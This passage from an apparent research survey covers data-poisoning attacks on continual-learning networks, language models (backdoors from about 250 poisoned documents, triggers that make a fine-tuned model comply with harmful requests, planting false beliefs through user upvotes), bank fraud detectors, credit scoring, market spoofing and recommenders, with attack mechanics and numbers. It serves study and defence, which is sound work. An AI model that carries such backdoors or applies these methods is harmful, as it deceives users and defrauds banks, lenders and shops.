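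maximize over δ: Σ L(x̂, ŷ; θ̃(δ)), with every value in δ smaller than ε

Here x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructed photographs and their labels, L is the model's error, and θ̃(δ) is the parameters the network would have after training on the noisy batch. Computing θ̃(δ) exactly would require repeating the whole training run for every candidate δ, so the attacker simulates only one training step instead.

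Abbasi and colleagues measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on each earlier batch since the network learned it. For a network trained with EWC on CIFAR-100 split into ten batches, forgetting was 5.2 points without an attack. It rose to 29.1 points with the attacker's noise, which was limited to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and to 12.2 points with random noise of the same size. The attack worked about as well with the reconstructed photographs as it would have with the real ones.

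This version of the attack is easy to notice because accuracy on the new batch also fell, from 68.3% to 25.5%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore tested a "cautious" attacker who tries to keep the new batch accurate. That attacker still caused 24.7 points of forgetting, but accuracy on the new batch was only 42.2%, which many operators would question. With a third of the noise, the cautious attacker still raised forgetting, but only to 9.5 points, and accuracy on the new batch was 58.8%. These numbers are not directly comparable with those of Pawlak and colleagues, whose network had to choose among all the classes. In the BrainWash tests, the network was given the batch each photograph belonged to and chose only among that batch's classes.

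In 2023, Kang, Shi and Zhang found a way to delay the damage without access to the model. The model they attack uses generative replay, which replaces a replay memory with a second network that produces imitations of old examples. According to Pawlak and colleagues, the poisoned examples carry a pattern that affects their labels, but the second network fails to reproduce it. The classifier learns from the pattern at first. When it later trains on imitations without the pattern, labels switch and forgetting increases.

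Pang and colleagues had already proposed another delayed attack in 2021, called accumulative poisoning, against models that learn from live data streams. The attacker sends a series of harmless-looking updates that prepare the model for a sudden collapse.

A delay between the poisoning and its effect makes a rollback harder. An operator who sees accuracy collapse will suspect the latest update and restore the version before it. After accumulative poisoning, that version is already primed, and the attacker may need only one more bad batch to cause another collapse. In the case of poisoned replay, the latest batch may be clean and the poison may have entered several updates earlier. These older attacks are best read as evidence of what a well-informed attacker could do, while the single-batch experiment is closer to what an outside supplier could try.

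### What photograph benchmarks leave out

Even without an attack, the sequentially trained network reached only 60.5% overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for joint training. Few banks would accept a fraud detector that lost a third of its accuracy. A bank that is allowed to keep its records would retrain on a window of them, which is a form of joint training. Under joint training, the distorted batch harmed only its own classes. The worst results therefore apply mainly to organizations that cannot keep old data, for example because of privacy rules.

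The benchmark batches also differ from business data, because each batch usually brings new classes and the old ones never return. A fraud detector has the same two classes, fraudulent and legitimate, in every update, and many of the same customers and shops reappear. Each clean update therefore reinforces much of what the model learned before. An attack that makes a model forget would probably do less damage under these conditions.

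In other ways, a business may be an easier target than a benchmark model. A bank's labels are often wrong and arrive late, whereas benchmark labels are correct and available immediately. But a criminal has to make real payments to change the bank's data, while an experimenter can change any pixel at no cost.

Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to losses, because it counts every error equally. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a detector that labels every payment legitimate is still 99.9% accurate. A poisoning attack could therefore be very costly to a bank while hardly changing the reported accuracy. A drop of ten points, on the other hand, may matter little if the errors are cheap to correct. Estimating the harm to a business requires knowing which cases the model gets wrong, how much each error costs and how soon someone notices.

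### Whether a backdoor survives later updates

A backdoor has to last until the attacker wants to use it, but every later update changes the parameters that contain it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) tested three established attacks on a network that learned CIFAR-10 in five batches with LwF: BadNets, which uses a fixed patch; an attack whose trigger varies from image to image; and a clean-label attack. They planted each backdoor in the first batch and kept the rest clean. At first, the network classified a photograph of a dog with the trigger as a cat. After two or three more batches, it classified the photograph as a dog. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the output showed that the network had shifted from relying on the trigger in the corner of the picture to relying on the dog's face.

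Guo and colleagues then looked for neurons, the small units that make up a network, whose weights change little. Over the next four batches, the weights of 200 neurons that were important for the first batch changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. A backdoor placed in the stable neurons should therefore last longer.

In their "latent" attack, the attacker controls the training of a single batch, finds the neurons that matter most for that batch, adds a small amount to the weights of most of them, and trains the network to associate these neurons with the trigger. The tests covered six training methods, with a fixed trigger on 5% of the first batch's photographs and only clean data in later batches. The backdoor usually worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs, and always on at least 82%. A text version used a baseball player's name as the trigger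 to make the model classify hockey messages as baseball. It still worked 85% of the time after ten batches.

Their second attack, called "blind", uses malicious code that changes how the network calculates its error. The code also inserts the triggers, so the attacker never needs to see the data.

A bank's customer could not carry out either attack, because both require control over training or over the program that performs it. Data poisoning usually requires less access than that. The people who have this control are staff, contractors and the publishers of free models and code that firms download. Even for attackers with this access, the evidence covers only five to ten batches, and a firm that updates weekly would go through that many within ten weeks.

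In most backdoor tests, the attacker poisons one batch and stops. But a customer who can only send data can keep sending it, and if their payments go into every update, they can renew a fading backdoor as often as necessary.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

A language model first learns from a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its maker may later fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers used to describe poisoning at either stage by the share of the training data that was poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more poisoned text.

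Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

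The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was not protected by being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

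The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a business would update a model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the downloadable model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

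This result concerns a different kind of harm from Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, which depends on the attacker's share of the data, and that may explain why the two seem to contradict each other. In a running average, every honest point pulls the centre back towards its proper place. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so clean documents do little to correct what the model has learned about it. If this explanation is right, a large volume of honest data protects a business much better against general drift than against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

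Long prior training on clean data did not protect the model either. In a second group of tests, Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved at three points in its pretraining and continued training them with poisoned data. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. At the same learning rate, about four fully poisoned batches were enough for each version, although the last had already seen four times as much clean text as the first.

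They also used Pythia to test what happens when the poisoning stops. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest. In a separate run, five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining left a backdoor that faded quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

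Immediately after the poisoning in that run, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes also made the model switch to German. Further training on clean text soon removed most of these false activations, while the real trigger still worked part of the time. This would have helped an attacker by making a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

The backdoors in Guo and colleagues' photograph tests disappeared much sooner than those in Pythia. A likely reason is that each photograph batch introduced new classes, which changed the network a lot, while Pythia continued training on the same kind of text. Most business updates are more like Pythia's, because this week's payments resemble last week's. An operator therefore can't count on a few clean updates to erase a backdoor.

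Fine-tuning may remove backdoors more thoroughly than continued pretraining does. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. They caution that these tests used fairly small models and a simple form of fine-tuning, and that Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors in larger models survived safety training. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language and compliance with harmful requests. It is not known whether 250 documents would be enough to produce a more complicated behaviour, such as approving a particular kind of invoice.

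### Poisoning through user ratings

Chatbot providers often ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some use these ratings to update the model. Such a model learns continuously from strangers, but they have less control over the training data than a data supplier does, because they choose only the question and the rating while the model writes the answer.

Earlier studies of this kind of training usually gave the attacker more control. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested attacks that added poisoned comparisons between answers to the training data to make a language model mention a chosen subject favourably or unfavourably. The attacks failed when the poison was too weak, and negative opinions were generally harder to plant than positive ones. An attacker targeting a shop's chatbot would therefore find it easier to promote their own brand than to disparage a competitor's.

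*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around the user's lack of control over the model's answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it comes up. The attacker also adds an ordinary question on the same subject to the prompt, so that the model's learned preference for the false statement carries over to other people's questions.

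The coin flip is there because of how the training works. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

r = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the updated model gives the answer and π₀ the probability before the update. The training method they mainly used tries to minimize

1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

for each rated answer. Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the strength of the effect and z is a baseline. An upvote therefore makes the answer more likely and a downvote makes it less likely. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, an upvote could not make the answer more likely. At about half the time, there is plenty of room for change.

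Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings and trained a model with seven billion parameters on them. In tests on made-up things, such as an animal called a "wag", 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. To estimate an upper limit on the attack's effect, they first put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. They report that the attack also works through prompts and votes alone, and that it can plant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

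Whether one user could do this to a commercial chatbot depends mostly on how much other users' ratings dilute the attacker's. The attacker supplied a tenth of the training examples in those tests, and a large service collects far more ratings than that attacker could match. Hillel and colleagues cite the result of Souly and colleagues as a reason to doubt that volume alone protects the model. That argument is strongest for subjects nobody else asks about, like the wag, because honest ratings of other answers do not correct the false one. False news about a large company would compete with many honest ratings of answers about it, so a small listed company that few people ask about would be a more promising target.

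## Simulated attacks on fraud detection, credit scoring and trading

A bank treats undisputed payments as legitimate, so any fraud that nobody notices in time is mislabeled in its fraud detector's training data. The faster banks and customers discover fraud, the fewer of these false labels there are.

### Late labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a bank took to block cards after fraud on a working card system. The bank had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts made at least one further payment within a day, so the detector usually scores more payments before anyone blocks the card.

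Online shops often learn of a fraud through a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank returns the money to the cardholder. Fraud labels based on chargebacks arrive late because cardholders need time to notice the misuse and file a dispute, as *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains. Investigators provide labels faster, but they can check only a limited number of alerts because there are so few investigators, according to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022).

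*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) tests a design that combines two models. The first trains on recent alerts that investigators have checked, and the second on payments whose labels arrive later. Investigators never see a fraud that raises no alert, so any false label goes to the second model. Waiting longer before assigning labels removes more of the false ones, but the detector takes longer to learn about new kinds of fraud. Poisoning is also hard to detect because the bank would normally check its detector against the same labels, a problem raised in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

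A hypothetical fraud detector flags any payment above three times the customer's average over the last 20 accepted payments. The average is €100, so the limit is €300. A thief spends €290, and this payment replaces an old one of €100 in the average. The average rises to €109.50 and the limit to €328.50. A payment of €320 then passes and, by replacing another €100 payment, raises the limit to €361.50.

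If the thief spends exactly the limit each time and the customer makes no payments in between, the limit passes €900 after ten frauds totalling about €5,060. The limit rises by more each time because it is a multiple of the average, whereas the radius in Kloft and Laskov's running average stays the same.

The customer's own payments slow this down. Let q be the share of payments that the thief makes, always at the limit, while the customer keeps spending €100. The average a settles where

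a = 3qa + 100(1 − q), so a = 100(1 − q)/(1 − 3q)

The limit levels off at about €386 if one payment in ten is fraudulent, and at €900 if one in four is. If the thief makes a third or more of the payments, the limit keeps rising. A customer who rarely uses the card is therefore a better target, unless someone disputes the first fraudulent payment and the bank removes it from the average.

### Two months of simulated theft

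Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness on online transfers from an Italian bank in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. The detectors' data covered 475,767 transfers by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015, and the attack ran over the last two months. About 1% of the transfers were frauds, nearly all of them artificial because the bank's records contained too few real ones.

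The attacker has already stolen the login details of 30 customers or infected their devices. They can watch these customers' transfers and send new ones, choosing the amount and time, but cannot set the labels. They first train a surrogate detector on 588,211 older transfers from the same bank, then draft transfers that fit each victim's habits and test them on the surrogate. If it rejects a transfer, they lower the amount and try again, or give up when the amount gets too small to be worth stealing. They submit the transfers that the surrogate accepts.

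The bank retrains its detector every one or two weeks on the transfers it has accepted. The attacker then starts another round with more and larger transfers. A greedy attacker could raise the amount by up to €5,000 per round, and a conservative one by up to €2,500. As soon as the detector flags a fraud, the bank puts that customer's account on hold and the attacker can no longer steal from it.

Paladini and colleagues attacked six fraud detectors. Two of them, logistic regression and a support vector machine, add up weighted features. Two others, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees. The fifth was a small neural network, and the sixth was an active-learning system that adds a search for unusual transfers to the same random forest. The table shows how much the greedy attacker stole in total, in thousands of euros, averaged over three simulations with the detectors retrained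 every two weeks. The second column shows the share of legitimate transfers that each detector wrongly flagged before any attack or defence.

| Detector | False alarms | Black-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 63 | 55 | 280 | 210 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 65 | 4 | 347 | 127 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 265 | 0 | 468 | 146 |
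| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 239 | 36 | 871 | 361 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 273 | 151 | 488 | 375 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 350 | 31 | 1,029 | 162 |

The white-box attacker could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector, so the bank never caught them. A gray-box attacker, who knew the detector's features and retraining schedule, had no consistent advantage over a black-box attacker, who knew nothing about it. In the tests where the attacker had limited knowledge, the undefended detectors eventually flagged a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but the attacker's weekly takings still grew by 21% to 128% on average.

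The two detectors that lost least to the black-box attacker also raised the most false alarms. A bank that reduces false alarms to avoid bothering customers may therefore make this attack easier.

The poison made up about one to four of every 10,000 transfers. By comparison, in *A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks*, which used a public dataset of card payments, researchers poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training records and 15% of the legitimate ones. Flipping that many labels would normally require access to the bank's stored data, whereas Paladini's attacker needs only the customers' accounts.

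It is less clear how much of the growth in losses came from poisoning. The attacker planned to steal more in each round anyway, and none of the experiments included a detector trained without the missed frauds. The detectors also use features such as the customer's total transfers over the past 30 days. An accepted fraud changes those features before any retraining, much as it raises the average in the 20-payment example.

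Weekly retraining made no substantial difference for most of the detectors. The exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where it nearly doubled the losses, to between €728,843 and €913,697. This suggests that retraining on the frauds helped the attacker in that case, although weekly retraining also gave the attacker more rounds to raise the amounts.

To defend against these attacks, Paladini and colleagues made artificial frauds from real transfers. They kept the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, and changed details such as the receiving account and the internet connection. They added the frauds that the detector missed to the training data, correctly labelled as fraud. With XGBoost, this almost completely stopped the black-box and gray-box attacks. The defence worked less well once a first fraud had got through, and it increased false alarms by 13% to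 83%, depending on the detector. In one test of the active-learning system, the attacker stole 32% more with the defence than without it. Two existing methods that flag unusual training records did not consistently help, because these frauds resemble the victim's ordinary transfers.

### What the bank simulation leaves out

The simulated customers never check their accounts, so an attacker can steal from them for two months, and the bank steps in only when its detector flags a transfer. In the card system described earlier, the bank blocked most affected cards within ten days. Acting that quickly would end many of the simulated attacks before the second round. The lack of customer checks is probably the simulation's most important departure from practice, because the attacker makes the largest transfers last.

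The data also contained no account balances or transfer limits. The greedy black-box attack on the support vector machine stole about €11,700 per customer, and the white-box attack about €34,300. Many customers would not have that much in their accounts, and a daily limit would stop the growth in stolen amounts early. The simulation left out the cost of infecting 30 devices, opening accounts to receive the money, and replacing those accounts when a bank closes them.

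Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would struggle to obtain real transfers, since banks do not publish them. In their simulation, the attacker had hundreds of thousands, all from the target bank. A surrogate trained on another bank's customers would probably predict less accurately what the detector accepts, but they did not test this.

The simulation is too favourable to the bank because it assumes that every fraud flagged for manual review leads to protection. At the volume in the test data, the false-alarm rates in the table mean roughly 120 to 260 false alarms a day for about 58,500 customers. A bank with few investigators would have to flag fewer transfers or leave some alerts unread, and either would help the thief.

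The omissions make the totals in euros a poor forecast of real losses. The comparisons between detectors are more useful, since all six were tested with the same unrealistic victims. The finding that a few dozen well-chosen transfers can get past a detector and into its training data also doesn't depend on victims being inattentive for two months.

### False borrowers

A lender waits much longer for its labels, because a borrower may default months after getting the loan. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats these missing labels as a separate problem from delay, because the model's decisions determine which labels exist.

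Some poisoning of credit-scoring models lasts much longer than the rest. If an attacker gets the model to approve bad borrowers, their defaults will eventually correct it, at the lender's expense. But if the attacker gets it to reject good borrowers, no repayments arrive to reveal the mistake, so the lender would have to approve some rejected applicants as a test to discover it.

The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes both outcomes as possible results of reversing the default labels on selected records. That attack requires access to the lender's database. An attacker without access has to create records by borrowing. In *POTs* (2018), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues considered this as a form of protest, meant to let people harmed by an automated system correct it without its operator's cooperation. In one of their case studies, a credit-scoring model shifts when the lender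 retrains it with loan applications that people could feasibly make.

The number of false records needed depends heavily on the type of model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), researchers added one to five poisoned rows to a model's training table and measured how often its output flipped for a chosen case. These were the success rates on a credit dataset:

| Model | 1 row | 2 rows | 3 rows | 4 rows | 5 rows |
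|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost | 20% | 62% | 85% | 95% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

A decision tree can keep splitting the data until a region contains only one record, so one false record can decide the output for applicants who resemble it. CatBoost also uses trees, but needed more false rows. Logistic regression applies the same weights to every applicant, and one record barely changes them. Across all the datasets, one false row failed to flip the random forest's output in only a few tests, and in those the table also held an exact copy of the chosen case with the correct label.

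Paladini and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the random forest losing far less money than logistic regression. Their trees had at most five levels, which makes regions containing a single record less likely. Their attacker also had to get each fraud past the detector before it could poison anything, while the researchers in the credit test inserted the rows themselves. Neither experiment shows that one type of model is safer in general.

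Flipping the decision for one applicant also doesn't show how much a lender's approvals would change overall. And a single row is harder to plant than the table suggests, because the attacker has to apply with a profile close to the target's, get the loan and wait for the lender to record the outcome. To plant a "repaid" record, they have to pay interest for months. If they plant a "defaulted" record, they keep the money but ruin the credit history of whichever identity they used. They cannot plant a "repaid" record for a type of applicant that the lender always rejects.

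Applicants can also affect the training data without meaning to. Someone who overstates their income to get a loan is practising evasion, the subject of *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026). But the loan's outcome later becomes a training example. If many such borrowers default, the model may learn that a high stated income is a weaker sign that a borrower will repay, and honest high earners could then get worse terms.

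Some lending models predict a number, such as an interest rate, instead of approving or rejecting applications. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression, a simple method for such predictions, and it included loan data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) examined attackers who try to do damage while avoiding detection. Most of the defences tested gave inadequate protection against these attackers on data that included interest rates from the online lender Lending Club. One method designed to reduce the influence of outliers did poorly on the loan data.

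The researchers shuffled the loans instead of keeping them in date order so that they could separate the effect of the poisoning from ordinary changes in lending. Their results therefore concern a model trained once on loans from mixed dates, not one that a lender retrains every month.

### Fake orders in simulated markets

A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of the current offers to buy and sell at each price. In spoofing, a trader places orders they do not want filled, to make demand or supply look larger than it is. For example, someone who wants to sell shares might place large buy orders just below the market price, wait for other traders to raise their bids, sell to them and cancel the fake orders.

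Wang and Wellman built a simulated market to study spoofing in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) developed it in a longer paper with the same main title. The traders buy and sell one security, and can observe its changing underlying value only with some error. Some, called zero-intelligence traders, ignore the order book, so a spoofer cannot influence them through it. Others use heuristic belief learning. They choose their price by estimating from recent orders how likely an offer at each price is to be accepted, and fake orders distort these estimates.

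This is poisoning in a weak sense, since the traders learn from false data. But they learn only from recent orders, so the distortion should disappear soon after the spoofer stops. The same probably applies to the simulation in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), which had 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast ones who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger fake orders harmed them more, up to a limit.

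In newer work, the spoofer is often a learning algorithm. Gu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to develop a spoofing strategy in a market similar to Wang's. It was highly profitable and did more damage to the market than the simple strategy from the earlier papers. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, argued that a trading algorithm can learn to manipulate the order book without anyone intending it, through a series of actions that are not manipulative individually. They found that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour this. Unintended manipulation is not data poisoning, but the misleading orders still enter the records from which other algorithms learn.

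Fake orders have a lasting effect on a trading firm's model only if the firm later retrains it on data that includes them. Suppose the firm trains a price predictor every night on the day's order books, each labelled with the price change that followed. If other traders react to fake buy orders, the price rises for a while. Over a short enough period, the label is then correct, and the model learns to give large buy orders more weight, which makes the next spoof more effective. If nobody reacts, the model learns to give the order book less weight, which protects it from spoofing but also makes it worse at using honest orders. The outcome would depend on how many other traders the spoofer can fool and how far ahead the model predicts.

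*When AI Meets Wall Street* describes a more direct way to change what a trading model has learned. The attacker calculates how profitable each training example would have been, swaps the "buy" and "sell" labels on the least profitable ones, and lets the firm retrain. Retraining on the swapped labels alters the model's parameters, but the attacker needs access to the firm's training data, whereas a rival on the exchange can influence only the orders and prices the firm records.

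The spoofer could profit either by changing a model or by misleading it for a moment, so profits alone are not enough to tell which happened. An experimenter could test this by letting the traders retrain on several days of spoofed data, removing the spoofer, and checking whether they still trade worse than traders who retrained on clean data.

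## Simulated attacks on retail recommenders, rankings and prices

Putting false data into a shop's recommender usually costs less than spoofing on a stock exchange, where the spoofer risks money because someone may fill the fake orders. Anyone with an account at the shop can rate a product, click on it or view it straight after another one, and some services also count visits from people who haven't logged in.

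Different recommenders use different parts of this data. One kind uses a table of ratings, with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Most of the table is empty, so the system estimates the missing ratings and recommends the products with the highest estimates. Another kind counts how often people view two products in the same session and uses the counts to fill lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A sequence-based recommender learns the order in which people view or buy things and predicts what comes next.

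### Fake ratings

Matrix factorization, a common way to fill in the table, describes each customer i by a short list of numbers uᵢ and each product j by another list vⱼ. Multiplying the two lists gives the estimated rating, which is high when the customer's tastes match the product's features. The system finds these numbers by minimizing the squared error on the ratings it already has, plus a small penalty λ on large values. If each list contains only one number, the result for a product is

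vⱼ = Σ(Mᵢⱼ · uᵢ) / (λ + Σuᵢ²)

where Mᵢⱼ is customer i's rating and both sums run over everyone who rated the product.

Each fake top rating pulls the product's profile towards the fake customer's profile. Suppose that ratings run from −2 to +2, every rater has u = 1, and the penalty is negligible. If a product has 100 honest ratings that average zero, five fake ratings of +2 raise its profile to 10/105, or about 0.1. If it has only four honest ratings with the same average, the five fake ratings raise its profile to 10/9, or about 1.1. New and rarely rated products are therefore the easiest to promote.

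*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) uses a program to choose the fake ratings. The attacker can add only a limited number of accounts, each of which can rate only so many films. The program starts with random fake ratings and trains the recommender on these and the real ratings together. It then calculates how a small change to each fake rating would affect the attacker's goal, such as raising the total of one film's predicted ratings among real customers. It adjusts each fake rating slightly to advance that goal, brings any that fall outside the permitted range back to its nearest limit, and trains the recommender again. It repeats these steps until the fake ratings stop changing much.

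The fake accounts also rate films that the attacker isn't promoting. These filler ratings determine each account's profile u. If an account gives high ratings to films that many customers like, its profile resembles theirs, and its top rating for the promoted film moves that film closer to their profiles.

Filler ratings can also disguise a fake account. When the program picked the filler films at random, a standard statistical test distinguished the fake accounts from real ones. Li and colleagues then tried a second method, which starts from typical ratings for each film and balances the attacker's goal against staying close to those ratings. With this method, the test found no clear difference between fake and real accounts, and the attack was only slightly weaker.

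The researchers tested both methods on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users, with varying percentages of fake accounts. Both did more damage than random fake ratings. But the researchers measured changes in predicted ratings, which don't show how many more people would have seen the promoted film in their recommendations. The attacks were also white-box, meaning the attacker had access to every customer's ratings and the recommender's settings, which few sellers would have. A fraud team can also look at much more than which films an account rated, including when the account opened and which internet addresses it uses.

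Fang, Gong and Liu later attacked the recommendation lists themselves in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020). Their method identifies the users who most influence whether a chosen product gets recommended.

### Fake visits on live services

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, went beyond public datasets and tested an attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. All five showed lists of items that people had also viewed. In YouTube's published method, the similarity of items i and j is

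s = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ counts the sessions in which someone viewed both, and wᵢ and wⱼ count each item's views.

Suppose an attacker wants a video with 1,000 views to appear beside another video, called the anchor, and nobody has yet watched both. The last video on the anchor's list has 5,000 views, 250 of them in sessions that included the anchor. The anchor's own views affect both similarities equally and cancel out. The attacker's video therefore gets onto the list when the number of fake co-visits, m, satisfies

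m / (1,000 + m) > 250 / 5,000

This takes 53 fake co-visits. If the attacker's video had only 100 views, six would be enough, although YouTube's system excluded videos with very few views. Amazon's published formula divides by the square root of wᵢ · wⱼ instead, so the first attack would take 119.

Each anchor requires a certain number of fake visits and reaches a certain number of people, so the attacker can calculate which combination reaches the most people within a budget. Removing a competitor from a list requires more visits because the attacker has to move several other items above it.

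The attacker needs to know how popular the items are. YouTube displayed view counts, but on the other services Yang and colleagues had to estimate popularity from features such as the number of reviews. In a simulation with 100,000 items, an attacker who could see only the recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew all the counts.

For the live test, the researchers chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. They spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and then attacked for three weeks from a single computer. A service costing about $10 a month let them switch between more than 100 internet addresses. On YouTube and eBay they made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 in three weeks. On Amazon and Yelp they made 3,000 every 12 hours.

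On average, each promoted YouTube video got onto the lists of more than 200 other videos. Those anchors had over 600,000 views in total, and the attack worked on more than half of the anchors selected. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared on the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, a promoted person appeared on about 15 additional lists. The eBay attack succeeded on a smaller share of its anchors than the YouTube attack, and Yang and colleagues attributed this difference to the hidden view counts.

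Each service also created some difficulties. eBay gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts. LinkedIn required detailed personal information, and they used five real people's accounts. Some positions on Yelp's lists never changed, possibly because businesses had paid for them. Amazon showed the view-based list only for products with few recent sales. Once sales rose, it switched to a purchase-based list, so an attacker would have had to make purchases to keep promoting a successful product.

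This is strong evidence that outsiders could change what large services recommended, since the services' own filters were running at the time. It is weaker evidence about the present, because none of the services asked the researchers' program to prove it was human, and Google had already described a more complex YouTube recommender that the researchers did not test. They counted appearances on lists, not sales, so the benefit to a seller is unknown.

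### Fake browsing histories

In earlier experiments, attackers typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of all users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, so large shops have often seemed safe. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this number with a "trigger item", a product that is easier to promote than the one the attacker wants to sell. The fake accounts interact with both products, so the recommender learns to recommend the trigger item widely and to associate the other product with it.

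The attacker trains a surrogate recommender on part of the data and tests which product responds best to a small amount of poison. In the experiments, Mao and colleagues created the fake accounts using half of each dataset, then trained the target recommenders on all of it. This imitates an attacker who uses an old public dataset while the shop keeps collecting new data.

In a simulated attack on a matrix factorization recommender using Amazon book data, ten fake accounts (0.1% of users) put the promoted book in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of targeted customers, up from zero. With five accounts, the share was 0.38%. An earlier attack method had no effect with either number of accounts.

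These gains are small in absolute terms. All the book results are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests that 1.14% is only 12 hits out of about 1,050. On a film dataset, three fake accounts raised exposure under matrix factorization from 5.36% to 6.51%, but the gains for the other two recommenders were below half a percentage point. Without poison, results for the same recommenders differed by up to 0.63 points between two sets of tests, so gains that small could be due to chance.

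Sequence-based recommenders let an attacker target people at a particular moment. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked a recommender built on a small language model, which represents each product as a short code and generates the code of the next product from a customer's history. The attacker adds fake histories that each contain a short lead-in, then a popular trigger product, then the product to promote. After retraining, the model should recommend the promoted product to people who have just looked at the trigger.

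To choose the lead-ins, the attacker queries the recommender before the attack. Good lead-ins contain products that it recommends often and already lead it to recommend the trigger. The fake histories then resemble paths that real customers are likely to take. This table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often the promoted product appeared in the top ten after the trigger:

| Dataset | Random lead-in, 0.5% fake | Chosen lead-in, 0.5% fake | Random lead-in, 1% fake | Chosen lead-in, 1% fake |
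|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

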